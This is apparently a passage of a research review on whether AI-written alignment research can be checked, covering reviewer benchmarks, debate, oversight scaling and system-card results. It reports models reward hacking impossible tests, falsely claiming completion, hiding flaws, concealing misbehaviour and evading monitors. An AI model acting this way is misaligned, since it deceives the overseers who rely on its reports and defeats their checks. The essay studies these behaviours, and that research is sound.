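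| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | A reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The models that answered reading questions had learned to invent statistics and to argue consistently for wrong answers. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

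This result supports the skeptics less strongly than it first appeared to. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code and point out in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model in the reading task wasn't given the passage, so it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The language model was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training therefore rewarded it for sounding right and gave it almost no way to learn to answer correctly.

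Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. They didn't repeat the human evaluation and tested only one of the three set-ups, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would approve from a properly trained model. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that they had limited the information deliberately as part of the design.

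The 2024 experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it is better evidence for the narrower claim that training a model to please a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones makes it more convincing without making it more accurate. Skeptics expect graders of hard-to-supervise alignment research to be in roughly that judge's position. The comparison is imperfect because an AI doing alignment research might know the right answer even when its graders don't, whereas the model in the experiment usually couldn't. Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry and say it has already come true in products trained on user feedback.

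The error rates measured before RLHF don't depend on the disputed training, and they were already high. People who were trying to judge correctly, and earned more when they did, still approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. An expert with a week to check would presumably do much better.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on the RLHF model. This is roughly what you would expect from Wentworth's story about the honest but useless answer. A tool built to detect deliberate deception may find nothing when a model has only picked up a convincing style.

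### Researchers looking for planted errors

Reviewers of AI-written research usually have more than three minutes. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave eight reviewers an hour each. DiscoveryAgent is a research agent that saves a record of every step it takes. The team had it model the effects of protein mutations, generated a paper about the work, and changed parts of the paper so that they misreported the code or logs.

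Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, with no AI help. The other four also had the full record and an audit agent, a language model that answers questions about the record and can rerun analyses.

| | Paper and code only | With the record and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

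Some of the 20 unmatched reports from the first group may describe real faults that nobody planted. But finding one planted error in four hours of work is a very poor result, and a careful comparison with the code or logs would have exposed the planted errors.

The second group had both the record and the audit agent, so its advantage may be partly due to the record. Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor did far better when it could read code and logs as well as the paper, so the record probably helps on its own. The size of the advantage is also very uncertain, because each group had four people and the tool's own developers ran the test.

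The audit agent made mistakes too. It reported a numerical error in the paper, but withdrew the claim after one participant doubted it and pointed to a figure in the paper. A participant who trusted the agent completely would have reported an error that wasn't there.

The most convincing example in the study is a fault nobody had planted. In an earlier run, the research agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to do without. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round, and the team restarted from a copy saved before that round, with tighter restrictions. Someone reading only the finished paper would have had little chance of noticing the download.

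Scientists outside machine learning have also noticed that AI reviewers check things that human reviewers don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 experts to judge reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and several were impressed that an AI had read a paper's code. One wrote that a "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". Another thought an AI's criticism seemed correct but admitted to not having gone through all the code. Pointing out a flaw makes it easy to confirm, but the reader still has to check the work.

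### AI reviewers working alone

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number that differs slightly between the abstract and the main text, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Twelve AI reviewing systems then read the papers. Each row below gives figures for the best system in that row, so the rows don't all describe the same system.

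| Kind of error | Best system, astrophysics | Best system, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Numbers | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| General, such as contradictions | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| All errors | 70.6% | 81.1% |

These figures are impressive for a review that needs no human labour, but they depend heavily on which model does the reviewing and what it is asked to do. When all three leading models got the same one-sentence request for a referee report, the best caught about 60% of the errors and the worst about 12%. Detailed instructions on what to check raised the scores of nearly every model. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of planted errors, cites an earlier study in which models missed flaws when asked for a general review but did better when told to look for errors.

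Access to tools isn't enough either. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. A system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, which was required to fetch them, caught far more citation errors in astrophysics. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew that literature well.

Even the best-scoring reviewer would leave many errors in the research behind a safety assessment. If ten studies each contain one serious error, and the reviewer has an 81% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.81^10, or about 12%. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught only 40.7% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, which makes the fairly good scores it gave 117 AI-written papers when Zhang and colleagues used it even less reassuring.

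For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in the unaltered papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were the exception. Judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. The judges were mostly AI systems and software checks, so these figures depend on how accurate those were.

AI review systems often miss different errors, which is a reason to use several. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up when several systems review the same paper.

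Queen and colleagues on the DiscoveryAgent team also found that AI auditors can miss omissions. They took 50 claims from a research agent's final report, falsified 25 and asked AI auditors to identify the false ones. The best auditor was almost perfect when it had DiscoveryAgent's organised records. But when the auditors had an ordinary coding agent's records, all three missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. Reusing data in this way makes a result look better than it is.

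This supports the commenter who told Carlsmith that a person can verify a gap an AI points out but can't verify that nothing is missing. An omission leaves no false sentence to find, so a reviewer has to know what should have been there. If a safety assessment left out a whole way for an AI to misbehave, the omission would be much harder to spot than a missing paragraph in a psychology paper.

### Errors that nobody planted

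Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. An experimenter usually plants an error by changing one part of a paper, which then contradicts another part. A natural error may run consistently through the whole paper, and the authors have already missed it in their own checks.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that used real errors, serious enough to need a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of the problems a model reported matched a known error. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors again. The models were older than those in the tests of planted errors, and some of the unmatched reports may have been real errors that nobody had corrected yet. Still, the gap between 21% on real errors and 81% on planted ones is large enough to suggest that benchmarks with planted errors overstate how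 well AI reviewers perform.

Checks on code can be much more thorough. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system whose checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, including invented values and a confusion between degrees and radians. However, its developers found that stricter reviewers also reject more sound work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* mentions a more extreme case, in which AI reviewers caught nearly all the planted flaws in statistical scripts but also objected to 17% to 50% of the correct ones.

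False alarms matter because people have to investigate them. If 5% of an AI agent's scripts are flawed and a reviewer flags all of those plus 30% of the sound ones, only about one flag in seven is correct. Investigating every flag uses up much of the time that automation saved, and after enough false alarms people may stop investigating properly.

### How critics and debate work

In the simplest form of scalable oversight, a critic model points out flaws in an answer, and a person checks the criticism before deciding whether to accept the answer.

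Debate adds an opponent:

1. One AI gives an answer and argues for it.
2. A second AI argues against it or defends a different answer.
3. They reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and developers can reward the winner in training.

In a debate over whether an honesty benchmark measures honesty, one AI might argue that it does by pointing to good results on new questions. Its opponent might reply that the new questions have the same format as the old ones. The judge can check this by reading a few. Proponents of debate hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

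Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who discussed hard questions with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI, including Leike, reported that critic models help catch bugs in code written by language models. According to a summary in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), another 2024 study found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach accurate conclusions, and that training the debaters to be more persuasive improved the results.

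These experiments all used tasks with known answers, and some weakened the judges artificially. In the 2024 debate study, the judges couldn't read the whole story the questions were about, so a debater could win by quoting a relevant passage that the judge could easily understand. People who supervise an advanced AI researcher might instead have every document but understand too little to use them.

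Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the evidence for debate has been mixed, especially when nothing is hidden from the judge. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI, on code and logic problems that a computer can mark. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify rather than testimony to summarise.

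Only three of the five pairs of models tested met these conditions, but those were the most capable pairs. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single independent criticism gave most of the benefit at a lower cost, which makes it more practical to use critics on a large scale.

A laboratory could test both conditions before relying on debate, as Elasky and colleagues suggest, but only on tasks where someone can grade the answers. For a fuzzy question about alignment, it couldn't directly test whether its critic was better than its judge.

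People may be better judges of debates than weak AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41% of the time before a debate and 58% afterwards, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the increase there, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the finding about weaker AI judges holds up, developers can't simply use cheap models instead of people to judge millions of debates.

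*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models in debates argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. This favours the truth when their beliefs are accurate, but if both debaters share a mistaken belief about alignment, it would make the mistake more persuasive.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on an honest debater being able to show the judge where an argument goes wrong. An obfuscated argument contains a false step that neither debater can identify. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime.

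A dishonest debater might want a judge to believe that 8,051, which is 83 times 97, is prime. The debater could split that claim into three: no number from 2 to 30 divides 8,051, none from 31 to 60 does, and none from 61 to 89 does. These ranges are enough because a number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root. An honest opponent would challenge the third claim, which is false, and the two debaters would narrow the range until the judge could check the division by 83 herself.

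Now suppose the number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. The honest debater can use other tests to establish that the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the claims about ranges is false. But to say which one, it would have to find a factor, which is practically impossible. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

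The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument with many steps, because a correct argument may have just as many. If she accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw, she will accept obfuscated ones, but if she doesn't, she will reject a lot of good research. A long safety assessment could contain an unfindable error of this kind even if nobody put it there deliberately.

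In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

Suppose the prover offers 100 claims and one of them is false, but nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so she has no reason to accept the conclusion. To do better, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, which it can't do reliably unless it can tell the false claim from the true ones. The prover therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

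This is a clever answer, but it's a mathematical result, not an experiment. It requires the honest prover to have an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates are slightly off, and nobody has shown that arguments about an AI's safety are like that. It also doesn't solve the problem Bowkis and colleagues raise of how to combine uncertain evidence that may all rest on the same assumption.

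### What happens when the author gets better

Skeptics expect checking to become less reliable as AI improves, and researchers can test this on questions with known answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then mark each other's answers as correct or incorrect without an answer key.

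The models rejected more correct answers on hard questions, perhaps because they worked out their own answer for comparison and got it wrong. A question's difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught.

The ability of the model that wrote the answer mattered much more for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly large model, rejected 68% of a small model's wrong answers in mathematics but only 17% of a stronger model's. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which made their mistakes easier to spot. Stronger models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so the whole solution looked sound.

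An example with partly invented numbers shows what this means for someone who relies on such checks. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct answers, the weaker author is right half the time, and the stronger author is right 90% of the time.

| | Weaker author | Stronger author |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right before checking | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the checker rejects | 68% | 17% |
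| Accepted answers that are right | 75% | 91% |

The stronger model's work is still more reliable, but the check adds almost nothing to that reliability. A developer who accepts the stronger model's answer is mostly trusting the model. In Carlsmith's terms, she is judging the worker and not the work, even if she thinks she is doing both.

Better checkers helped on medium-difficulty questions but not much on hard ones. In mathematics, the checkers' accuracy on hard questions levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard reasoning questions, some did worse than guessing.

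These results fit the skeptics' prediction better than any others on checking, because the errors arose naturally and nobody trained the authors to fool the checkers. But the models were small or are now old, and they checked each answer by reasoning, without running code or looking anything up. The best AI reviewers of 2026 do both. The pattern might also differ for people, or for checkers that can question the author. Zhou and colleagues could measure it only because all their questions had definite answers. On a task without definite answers, a developer would see her checker approve more of the work as the author improved, but couldn't tell how much of that was real progress.

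### How large a gap an overseer can cope with

For bootstrapping to work, each AI has to supervise a slightly stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat this as a contest and measure it with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. A player 400 points behind should win about one game in 11.

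They fitted this model to four games between an overseer and a stronger AI: debate, the party game Mafia (in which some players hide which side they are on), a game about hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. For each game, they estimated how an AI's rating depended on its general ability. The rating stayed flat for AIs too weak to play, rose steadily with ability, and levelled off once AIs had mastered the game, so making an overseer more intelligent beyond that point does not improve its play.

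Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which each AI, once its overseer trusts it, oversees the next. They worked out when such a chain succeeds and how many steps it should have. Invented numbers show why more steps aren't always better. Suppose an overseer catches a misbehaving AI of its own ability 95% of the time, and people want to reach an AI that is 400 points stronger. With *n* equal steps, the rating gap at each step is 400/*n*, and the chance that the overseer wins every time is

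(1 / (1 + 10^(1/*n*) / 19))^*n*.

The 19 comes from the overseer's odds of 19 to 1 against an equal.

| Number of steps | Overseer's chance at each step | Chance of succeeding at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 86% | 73% |
| 4 | 91% | 70% |
| 8 | 93% | 58% |

Two steps are better than one because the gap in ability at each step is smaller, but eight are worse than one because an overseer fails 5% of the time even against an AI of equal ability, and those risks add up. Developers who take small steps therefore need an overseer that is extremely reliable against an AI of about its own ability, and it would be useful to measure that reliability before the chain begins.

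Researchers can measure this in a game because the rules determine who won and everyone learns the result. To draw the same curve for alignment research, a developer would need to know how often her overseers had wrongly approved a safety assessment. The stand-ins that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, such as non-specialist supervisors, could give her a curve for AI systems up to about the level of the specialists who grade the work. Beyond that level, she would have to guess how the curve continues.

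## Records of how AI systems behave on tasks they cannot honestly complete

AI-generated research needs more checking the more often AI systems pass off bad work as good. Developers can measure how often this happens by giving a model an impossible task, where the only honest response is to report failure.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a function that passes two tests. One requires the function to return 4 when it receives 2, and the other requires 5 for the same input. An honest agent would point out the conflict. A less honest one might do any of these:

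- overclaim carelessly, by reporting that the function is finished without having run both tests
- reward hack, by writing code that recognises which test is running and returns the number that test expects
- scheme, by faking success as part of a covert plan, such as earning enough trust to get access to the company's training code

Overclaiming or reward hacking alone is enough to produce convincing but wrong research if reviewers miss it. The prediction that checking research is as hard as doing it doesn't depend on the AI's motives, because an honest mistake can be as hard to find as a deliberate one. Motives matter much more to the prediction that an AI must be aligned before it can help with alignment. Bad habits are enough to support the weak version of this prediction, but the circularity argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is mainly about AI that schemes. Bowkis and colleagues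 don't count an isolated reward hack as scheming, so a high rate of cheating is not in itself evidence for the book's argument.

### Cheating and false reports

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic gives its models coding problems with no honest solution and counts how often they try to cheat the tests. It then repeats the experiment with an instruction not to cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite the result for Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. Anthropic's figures for that model and four earlier ones are:

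| Model | By default | When told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The default rate has barely moved. All ten figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attempts per model under each condition. If that's right, a measured rate of 45% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 60%, and the slightly lower figure for Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. The drop from 37.5% for Opus 4.6 to 12.5% for Opus 4.7, both measured when Anthropic told the models not to cheat, is probably not due to chance.

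So a developer can prevent most of this cheating by asking, at least with Opus 4.7 on this kind of problem. But the model still cheated on one attempt in eight, which is a lot after a direct instruction. Instructions also haven't always worked. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports cheating rates on impossible tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of them by default and 3.8% when told not to, while Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0% by default and 31.6% when told not to.

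A second kind of test looks at what the model reports afterwards. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. In 29% of samples, the model falsely claimed to have completed it, compared with 7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4.

Most real tasks are possible, so false reports will be rarer in ordinary use. But they make up a larger share of an agent's reports as its work gets harder. Suppose that an agent always reports its genuine successes, and that it falsely claims success on either 7% or 29% of the tasks it can't complete. The share of its completion reports that are false would then be:

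| Tasks the agent can complete | If it lies about 7% of the rest | If it lies about 29% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 22% | 54% |

An agent that is mostly reliable on routine engineering could be wrong more than half the time when it claims success on research near the limit of its abilities, even if it is no less honest. This is a particular problem for alignment research because developers most want help with the problems they haven't been able to solve.

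The evidence on newer models is mixed, and the tests measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, for instance by taking actions nobody asked for, although the absolute rates remain low. Outside testers detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's largest model, than in any earlier public model they had tested with the same agent software.

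Models' behaviour on such tasks does not seem to improve or worsen steadily from one release to the next. A heavy user of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, commenting on LessWrong, thought it improved in GPT-5.2, became much worse in GPT-5.3, improved a little in GPT-5.4 and got worse again in GPT-5.5. The user still found Claude worse overall. That is one person's impression, but it fits the published figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models have become better at obeying an instruction not to cheat, but there is little sign that either company has solved the underlying problem.

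### Overselling work that is hard to check

Impossible coding tasks are clear-cut because any apparent success must be fake. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, describes what happens on less clear-cut work. Greenblatt had been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects, often with several agents working without supervision. He found that the models regularly oversold their results, played down problems and stopped before they had finished.

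In one case, he asked for a set of questions that each took several steps of reasoning to answer. The AI's questions gave away the answer to one of the steps, which defeated the purpose. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention the flaw. It identified the flaw immediately once he asked whether there were any issues.

In another case, several agents had worked separately on improving a score, and Greenblatt asked another AI to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had got its excellent score by blatantly cheating. When asked, the merging AI admitted it had known this, but it hadn't clearly pointed it out, so Greenblatt wasted time combining the fake approach with real work.

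He tried to fix these problems with a checklist that the AI had to complete before it could stop. To exit, the AI had to print a statement that it had done the whole task thoroughly, and it sometimes printed the statement when it was false.

He also used separate AI reviewers, which helped more, but they had several weaknesses:

- Agents that appointed their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a gentler review.
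- Some reports persuaded reviewers that an agent had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- Reviewers' scores could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

He estimates that he solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another with remedies designed for each. The work took his own judgement, so a laboratory couldn't simply automate it.

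Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He guesses that the models picked up habits from training on tasks where the grader couldn't tell good work from work that looked good. He doesn't think they have a coherent hidden goal or are deliberately sabotaging anything. In a note on the post, a moderator argued that if succeeding and looking successful get the same reward, and looking successful takes less effort, training will tend to produce models that try to look successful.

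Greenblatt acknowledges that his concern resembles what Wentworth predicted in 2022. He thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially where it is hard to check. If he's right, looking at the output will become a worse way to judge it. He expects this to slow safety research more than capabilities research, because more of safety research is hard to check, although he thinks the difference is modest so far.

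His account is one expert's experience rather than a measurement. He chose tasks near the limit of what the models could do, and he says that people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming should see less of this. He also couldn't always tell whether a model was being misleading or just wasn't good enough to notice the problem.

He made predictions that will help test his view. He gave about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a quick check doesn't help. These are largely the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

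Greenblatt found that models generally admit to problems when asked, but asking isn't always enough. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor who wrote a paper with Claude's help. Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make graphs match instead of looking for the actual errors. After correcting these, he asked Claude to look for more mistakes, and it found none. He then discovered that it had left one source of uncertainty out of a graph because it considered the effect too large, and had smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

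Schwartz could do that because he is an expert in the subject, and the missing uncertainty was a standard part of the calculation.

### Replies to Greenblatt

The most substantial reply came from a commenter who works at an AI company and sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned". The commenter accepted Greenblatt's observations and said they showed the problem was more common than expected, but argued that several worse things people had feared a few years earlier hadn't happened. In the commenter's view, current models don't seem to pursue harmful goals persistently, manipulate their own training or systematically undermine oversight, and their bad habits are easier to detect than a strategy would be.

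The reply also gives a reason for optimism about the plan. If scheming appears only in more capable models than people expected, developers are more likely to have human-level automated alignment researchers before they have to deal with scheming. That would weaken the argument that any AI good enough to help is already too dangerous to use.

Even so, the same commenter did not think current models were aligned enough to automate alignment research. The two sides therefore agree that the models' current habits are a problem for that work, and they disagree mostly about how encouraging the absence of scheming is.

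In the discussion under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt replied that he had never expected much scheming at this level of capability. He thought he would have given about a 2% chance that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would be a schemer, so not finding one should change his views little. He was more surprised that companies released models that so obviously reward hacked, because he had expected reward hacking to be easy to train away.

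Another commenter worried that even if developers fixed the overselling, models that honestly reported what they believed might still be unable to solve hard alignment problems, and might produce solutions that look good both to people and to the models themselves. The commenter suggested this might be the more serious problem because it is harder to detect. Users can tell when a model hasn't finished a programming task, but they have no visible sign that a sincere answer to a conceptual question is wrong.

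Others pointed out that people in large organisations also hide mistakes and exaggerate their achievements, for much the same reasons, and that an AI's behaviour may be easier to change than an organisation's. This is a fair point about ordinary work, but an easier change helps only if developers can tell whether it has worked. On hard-to-check tasks, they may instead have trained the AI to exaggerate more skilfully.

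One suggestion for avoiding that difficulty is to wait. People may be unable to judge a strategic plan on the day an AI writes it, but six months later they can see which of its predictions came true, and developers could train on those results. This seems a good way to improve forecasting and planning. It would help less with a safety assessment, because the developer would already have deployed the AI by the time anyone could check the assessment's predictions.

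### How cheating changes a measurement

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI agents, had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

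METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
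| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length, and cheats more often on the longer ones:

| Task length | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 |
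| 8 hours | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate falls from 80% to 50% to 20% as tasks get longer, and its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 8 hours. If the tester leaves out the cheated attempts, the rate reaches 50% at 16 hours, but that rate is based on only four tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 80% at 16 hours, so the horizon must be longer than any of the tasks, and the tester can only guess how much longer.

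None of these rules for scoring cheated attempts is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate its ability. Leaving cheated attempts out removes much of the evidence about the hardest tasks. METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

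METR could also reclassify only the cheating it detected. If the tester in the example missed half the cheating on the longer tasks, the model would appear to solve seven of the 8-hour tasks and five of the 16-hour ones. Its measured time horizon would double from 8 to 16 hours, and nobody would know it was wrong. Anthropic faced the same limit when it excluded the cheating it had detected in its automated researchers' work.

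METR warns that the wording of the instructions and the software around a model can affect how often it cheats, so the high rate may not be due to GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The evaluation also wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post after METR used confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

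### Evidence about scheming

Some recent incidents look more deliberate than careless reporting would. OpenAI told METR about internal cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An early version of Mythos Preview never started a task it had delegated to another agent. When the user asked why the task was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said checking would cause further delay. Anthropic reported that such behaviour was very rare in early versions and that it found no clear cases in the final one.

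A model might conceal a mistake only to get through the current task, so concealment isn't necessarily scheming. It is still worse than an ordinary reward hack for a developer who relies on the model's reports. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which examines deliberate research sabotage, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often openly refused the research tasks they were given.

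METR was somewhat reassured by how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, OpenAI would probably also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its decision not to train the model's written reasoning to look good, since such training would give the model a reason to hide its intentions there.

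OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a test of whether the model could follow instructions about its own written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 50,000 characters long, the model succeeded only 0.2% of the time, so it probably couldn't disguise long chains of reasoning very well either.

OpenAI uses an AI monitor to rate its agents' behaviour by severity, and people mainly review cases at level 3 or above. To test how the monitor would handle new kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3, so people might never have looked at most of them. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that would pick out unusual behaviour at lower levels.

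Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score was against its interests. It didn't, and got 99.6% of the answers right in one such test. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it might be in an alignment test. The score is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

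Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the alignment risk from Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time, as very low, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. That could be correct even if both models oversell their research, because a model can be unreliable without posing much danger. But Greenblatt's experience is a reason for some caution about such ratings. He found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than he would have expected from their system cards, partly because he used them in unusual ways and perhaps partly because Anthropic had improved their behaviour on its own tests more than their behaviour in general.

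Lower rates of bad behaviour in future models would also be hard to interpret, because they could mean either that training had worked or that models had learned to avoid the monitors. METR writes that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models misbehaved much less. It adds that outsiders can't determine which explanation is right by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Greenblatt calls the two possibilities "Easyland", where AI systems aren't scheming, and "Lurkville", where they are scheming but waiting. The two look the same as long as nobody catches a system scheming. He thinks developers could tell them apart only while confident that their AI systems aren't capable enough to scheme undetected.

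## AI-written papers and mathematical proofs after release

Once a company publishes its AI's research, anyone can check it, and some readers would be glad to find a mistake. But nobody knows how many errors a published paper contains, so the number readers find doesn't show how many they missed.

Mathematics is a useful comparison for alignment research because a computer can check a proof. Wentworth has always agreed that mathematics is easier to check, so problems with AI-written mathematics would be a bad sign for subjects where checking is harder.

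### How forums and archives treat AI writing

Alignment researchers often publish their work first as forum posts. The forum LessWrong adopted rules on AI writing because more and more submissions looked partly or wholly AI-written. It banned AI text from first-time writers and told established users not to submit output they had barely edited. A later policy requires authors to put AI text in marked blocks, and software rejects posts that score too high on a detector of AI writing, even from established users. The rules presumably affect the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for alignment researchers, because its posts also appear on LessWrong.

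In a LessWrong discussion of the site's earlier rules, a reader asked why it shouldn't accept an AI-written post as good as a human one. Someone replied that "people who can't write well usually can't discern well either", so the AI posts people actually submit are much worse on average. Wentworth makes the same point about clients with bad taste.

The EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, gave a reason even closer to the skeptics' prediction. Its announcement described many posts that look well written and worth reading but contain almost no ideas. The forum chose to require disclosure and make low-quality posts less visible, leaving readers to decide what to read.

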